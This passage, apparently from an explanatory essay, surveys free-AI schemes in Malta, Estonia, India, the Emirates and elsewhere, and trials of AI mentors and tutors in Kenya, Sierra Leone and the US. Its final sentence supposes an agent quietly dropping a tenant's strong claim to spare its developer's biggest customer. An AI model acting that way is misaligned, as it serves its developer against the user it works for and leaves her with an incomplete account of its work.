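| India | Gemini Pro | Customers of the phone company Jio | 18 months | Google |

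The Indian offers were promotions. Malta and Estonia run theirs as public programmes, but neither seems to give anyone a legally enforceable right to the service.

Malta comes closest to a universal scheme. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that it would provide ChatGPT Plus, which normally costs $20 a month, to all Maltese citizens who completed a University of Malta course on using AI. More than 29,000 people started the course in the first seven weeks and 15,839 finished, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). By early November, about 50,000 had applied and 32,000 had finished. NDTV puts the population at about 574,000, so 5.6% of residents had finished the course, or slightly more excluding children under 14. That is respectable for a voluntary course after half a year, but the people who sign up first are probably not those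 who most need help.

These figures count completed courses, and there seems to be no published evaluation of how people then used their subscriptions. The Maltese also don't know what their government is paying OpenAI or what the company has to provide in return, because the contract is secret. When the opposition MP Darren Carabott asked for it, the economy minister refused to publish it because it contained commercially sensitive information, but offered to show it to him in confidence (Illum, *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*). OpenAI's announcement likens AI to electricity, but unlike electricity, the subscription requires a course and ends after a year.

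Malta could still find out what the subscriptions achieve. If it gave out some of the next places by lottery, it could compare winners' and losers' earnings in the tax records a year later. With 2,000 people in each group, it would have about a four in five chance of detecting an average difference of 0.09 standard deviations, which is a small effect. (A standard deviation measures how widely a result varies between people.)

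Estonia planned a proper test of its programme, AI Leap, from the start. The programme covers all 154 upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers in the first year. According to Apolitical, a network for public servants, its app asks students questions before helping them, so that they don't simply copy an answer. The pilot year cost €4 million, or about €160 for each student and teacher, with the education ministry paying half and private partners the other half. Researchers at the University of Tartu and Stanford are working with OpenAI on a randomised trial of how the app affects learning. They expected results by the end of 2026.

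Until those results appear, the available numbers measure only use. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that its service "now reaches over 20,000 students" in Estonia. In March, about two months after students got access, 7,700 had activated their accounts and just under half of those used the app each week, so fewer than one in five eligible students were weekly users. *Tehisaru* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, draws on interviews with 22 students and 11 teachers at five schools. The gap between the schools surprised the article's author most, because in some of them people couldn't even create an account or change a password. AI Leap is nevertheless growing. Estonia plans to train 48,000 students and 6,700 teachers over two years, according to Euronews (2026).

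Results from other countries also don't show whether students learned more. OpenAI reports that 44,000 active educators in Kazakhstan sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month of a national scheme, or about one a day each, and that nine in ten of those surveyed found the service useful. University staff in Slovakia estimated that the service saved them about five hours a week.

### Free offers in India and rumours in the Emirates

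In India, companies gave AI away to win customers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025) describes OpenAI's offer as a bid to capture a market of 1.4 billion people. Users had to provide a payment method so that OpenAI could charge them 399 rupees (less than $5) a month after the free year (The Week's *ChatGPT Go 1-year free trial for Indian users comes with THIS catch* (2025)). The company also reserved the right to end the promotion at any time. Bharti Airtel (2025) offered all its customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, worth 17,000 rupees. Partway through that year, users found they now had to enter a card. An analyst told Business Today (2026) that this would show Perplexity which users were serious about paying. The card requirement would also shut out people without cards, who are among those a public guarantee would be meant to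 serve.

The offers attracted many users. India's share of Perplexity's daily users worldwide rose from 7% to more than a third. But in November 2025 only 20% of Perplexity's monthly users in India opened the app on a given day, compared with 46% for ChatGPT and 14% for Gemini, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Perplexity Premium Plans Go Free In India*. Americans spent about 21% more time a week on the leading chatbot apps than Indians did that year (Powered by AI's *India’s AI boom pushes firms to trade near-term revenue for users*). These figures don't measure whether people earned more or learned anything, and there seems to be no evaluation that does.

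The first free years of ChatGPT Go ran out in November 2026. People who cancelled at that point lost less than they would have a year earlier, because OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?* now lists unlimited everyday text chats for free users too. They mainly gave up higher limits on things like file uploads and data analysis. When companies raise the free minimum themselves, a government that guarantees only basic chat adds very little. To add more, it would have to pay for what companies still ration, such as long stretches of agent work.

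The best-known national scheme, free ChatGPT Plus for everyone in the United Arab Emirates, may never have existed. Many news outlets reported it in May 2025, but Khaleej Times found that the reports seemed to rest on one sentence in OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, which said the country would "enable ChatGPT nationwide" under a deal to build a data centre. The sentence didn't mention Plus or a price, and residents could already use ChatGPT. The National (2025) reported that talks about free subscriptions were under way, but OpenAI declined to comment and no such offer seems to have followed. People in the Emirates have received narrower help. The Star's *Tech giants are racing to embed AI in schools around the globe* (2026) reports that Microsoft agreed to supply AI tools and training to more than 200,000 students and educators. Abu Dhabi also began a large AI training programme for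 its residents in October 2026.

Lee Jae-myung promised free AI for every South Korean citizen in the campaign that won him the presidency in June 2025. His government started by choosing five teams that August to develop Korean models, but it did not yet offer citizens a subscription. In July 2026, Malaysia's prime minister made a smaller offer of free AI subscriptions for 100,000 people aged 18 to 30 (The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026)).

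### Equal access, unequal benefit

Trials give better evidence of what people gain, because they compare people who got a tool with similar people who didn't. Nicholas Otis and colleagues ran a trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. A randomly chosen group could ask an AI business mentor for advice over WhatsApp, while the others got a standard training guide. The study was published in 2026 but used GPT-4, a model from 2023.

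On average, the mentor had no clear effect on revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing well did about 15% better with the mentor, and those whose businesses had been struggling did about 8% worse. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. The difference seems to have come from which suggestions owners chose and how they carried them out. Struggling owners were more likely to follow generic tips such as cutting prices, which can easily lose money for a shop with thin margins.

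This result counts against the idea that equal access will narrow the gap between people. It comes from one trial with an old model that could only give advice, and results for subgroups are less reliable than averages. But a better model wouldn't necessarily fix the problem, because the problem was one of judgement.

A newer experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning studied 515 start-ups that all had access to AI. They showed a random half how other companies had reorganised their work around it. Those start-ups found 44% more uses for AI than the rest and went on to earn about 1.9 times as much revenue. So even among technically skilled founders, many hadn't worked out where AI would help them most.

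In other settings, AI helps the least experienced most. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers whose employer gave them an AI tool that suggested replies. With the tool, workers solved about 15% more problems per hour on average. The least experienced or skilled solved about 30% more, while the best workers gained little. These workers had a narrow task and a suggested answer, whereas a Kenyan shopkeeper had to decide which of several plausible ideas suited her shop. A guaranteed agent might similarly reduce differences in how well tenants file deposit claims, but increase differences in how well people do when they start a business.

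### Three trials of AI tutors

The most direct evidence on whether people keep what they gain comes from education, because researchers can test students without the tool. Three trials reported in 2026 gave very different results.

In Sierra Leone, students' mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations after they used Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks in lessons led by their teachers, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026). That increase would lift a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. It is more than students there typically learn in a year, and the strongest students gained the most.

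In *One Click Away*, a study of 18 middle schools in Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) found that students who used the learning site Khan Academy with an AI tutor made small gains, about the same as students who used the site without one. The students who had the tutor seldom opened it. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors at an American university. They found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

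The trials differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. But the one that worked best had a teacher who made sure students used the tutor, and the Tennessee result shows what can happen without that. A simple formula helps to explain it:

average gain per person offered a tool = share who use it × average gain among users

If a fifth of students use a tutor and gain 0.26 standard deviations, the average gain across all students is only about 0.05. A government can therefore get more from raising the share of people who use a decent tool than from buying a slightly better one. If the tool harms students, though, wider use makes things worse. *Frequent use of artificial intelligence may hinder students’ academic performance* (Research in Estonia, 2025) describes a study of 231 University of Tartu students that suggests such harm is possible, although students who were already struggling may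 have turned to AI more often.

### What people ask for

Records of ordinary use show what people want from AI outside planned lessons. The largest published study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by economists at OpenAI and several universities, classified more than a million conversations. By mid-2025, over 70% of messages were unrelated to paid work, compared with about half in mid-2024. Nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, information or writing. Use was growing fastest in poorer countries.

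Richer countries still use AI more. Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use its Claude models, found in September 2025 that a country with 1% higher income per person had about 0.7% more use per person. At that rate, a country twice as rich as another would have about 60% more use per person. The January 2026 index found that people in poorer countries were more likely to use Claude for coursework, while people in richer countries were more likely to use it for work or personal matters.

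AI use outside paid work shouldn't all be counted as consumption. A tenant who asks how long her landlord has to repair a leak isn't at work, but the answer may be worth more to her than a day's wages. Conversely, a worker who writes reports twice as fast with AI may gain little if her employer then expects twice as many. Usage records end with the conversation, so they can't show whether the tenant got her repair. They also mostly predate agents such as Dots and Muse.

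### What an agent can't supply

Sharp and colleagues compare people's agents by availability, quality and quantity, but what a person can do with an agent also depends on what else she has. Suppose the tenant's agent finds a flat that is $200 a month cheaper. She would recover the cost of moving in just over a year, but she needs $2,500 upfront for a deposit, the first month's rent and a van, and she has $300 in the bank. A second agent, or a better one, could find her more flats, but she still couldn't afford to move.

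Money alone can sometimes help people in ways that advice can't. In northern Uganda, Christopher Blattman, Nathan Fiala and Sebastian Martinez studied a programme that gave groups of young people grants, worth an average of $382 per person, to start a trade. The recipients already had ideas but lacked the tools or training to carry them out. Four years later, they earned 38% more than applicants who had missed out. By the ninth year the others had caught up in earnings, so even a large gain in capacity may not last. A government that wants people to act on an agent's advice might do well to add a modest grant, at least for people without savings.

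Legal standing also matters. A new law protected the London renter, but someone who is in the country illegally, or who rents a room without a written agreement, may get an equally good draft and be afraid to send it. A change in the law would help that person far more than extra tokens.

Time is the resource that agents seem most likely to provide, but people need some free time to start using one. Someone with two jobs and a sick parent may not get around to a course like Malta's, or may never spend the evening it takes to give an agent access to her lease, bank account and messages. A scheme that requires these steps in advance will mostly reach people who are already fairly well organised. Help from a librarian or a tenants' union might bring in more of the people it misses than another year of free access would.

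Finally, people need to know what to delegate and when to overrule the result. The client at the Sussex housing clinic, for instance, needed somebody to remove the weak claims.

### Will better agents need less skill?

Better agents could solve this last problem. Early users of ChatGPT had to know what to ask, but a good agent could read the lease, notice that the landlord had never protected the deposit and offer to file a claim. Muse already makes unprompted suggestions. If agents keep improving, someone who has never written a prompt could get roughly what an expert gets today.

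The customer-support study gives this some support, since the least skilled workers gained most when the tool proposed the next step. An experiment by Eaman Jahani and colleagues gives more mixed evidence. They asked about 1,900 people to recreate pictures with either the image model DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3. People with the newer model got closer to the originals. About half of the improvement came from the model itself and the other half from users writing better prompts once they saw what it could do. When the researchers had another AI rewrite people's prompts, the results got worse, often because the new prompt departed from what the user had meant.

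These were image models from 2024 or earlier, and today's agents are much better at working out what somebody wants. But the agents in Anthropic's book-trading experiment still had too little information about their users' tastes. Better agents will probably require less technical skill but still depend on users knowing what they care about. Longer conversations with an agent could help with that, and they require no special training.

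An agent that needs little direction also leaves more decisions to its developer. If the tenant never learns what a reasonable claim looks like, she can't tell whether her agent dropped eight weak grounds or a strong one that would have embarrassed the developer's biggest customer.
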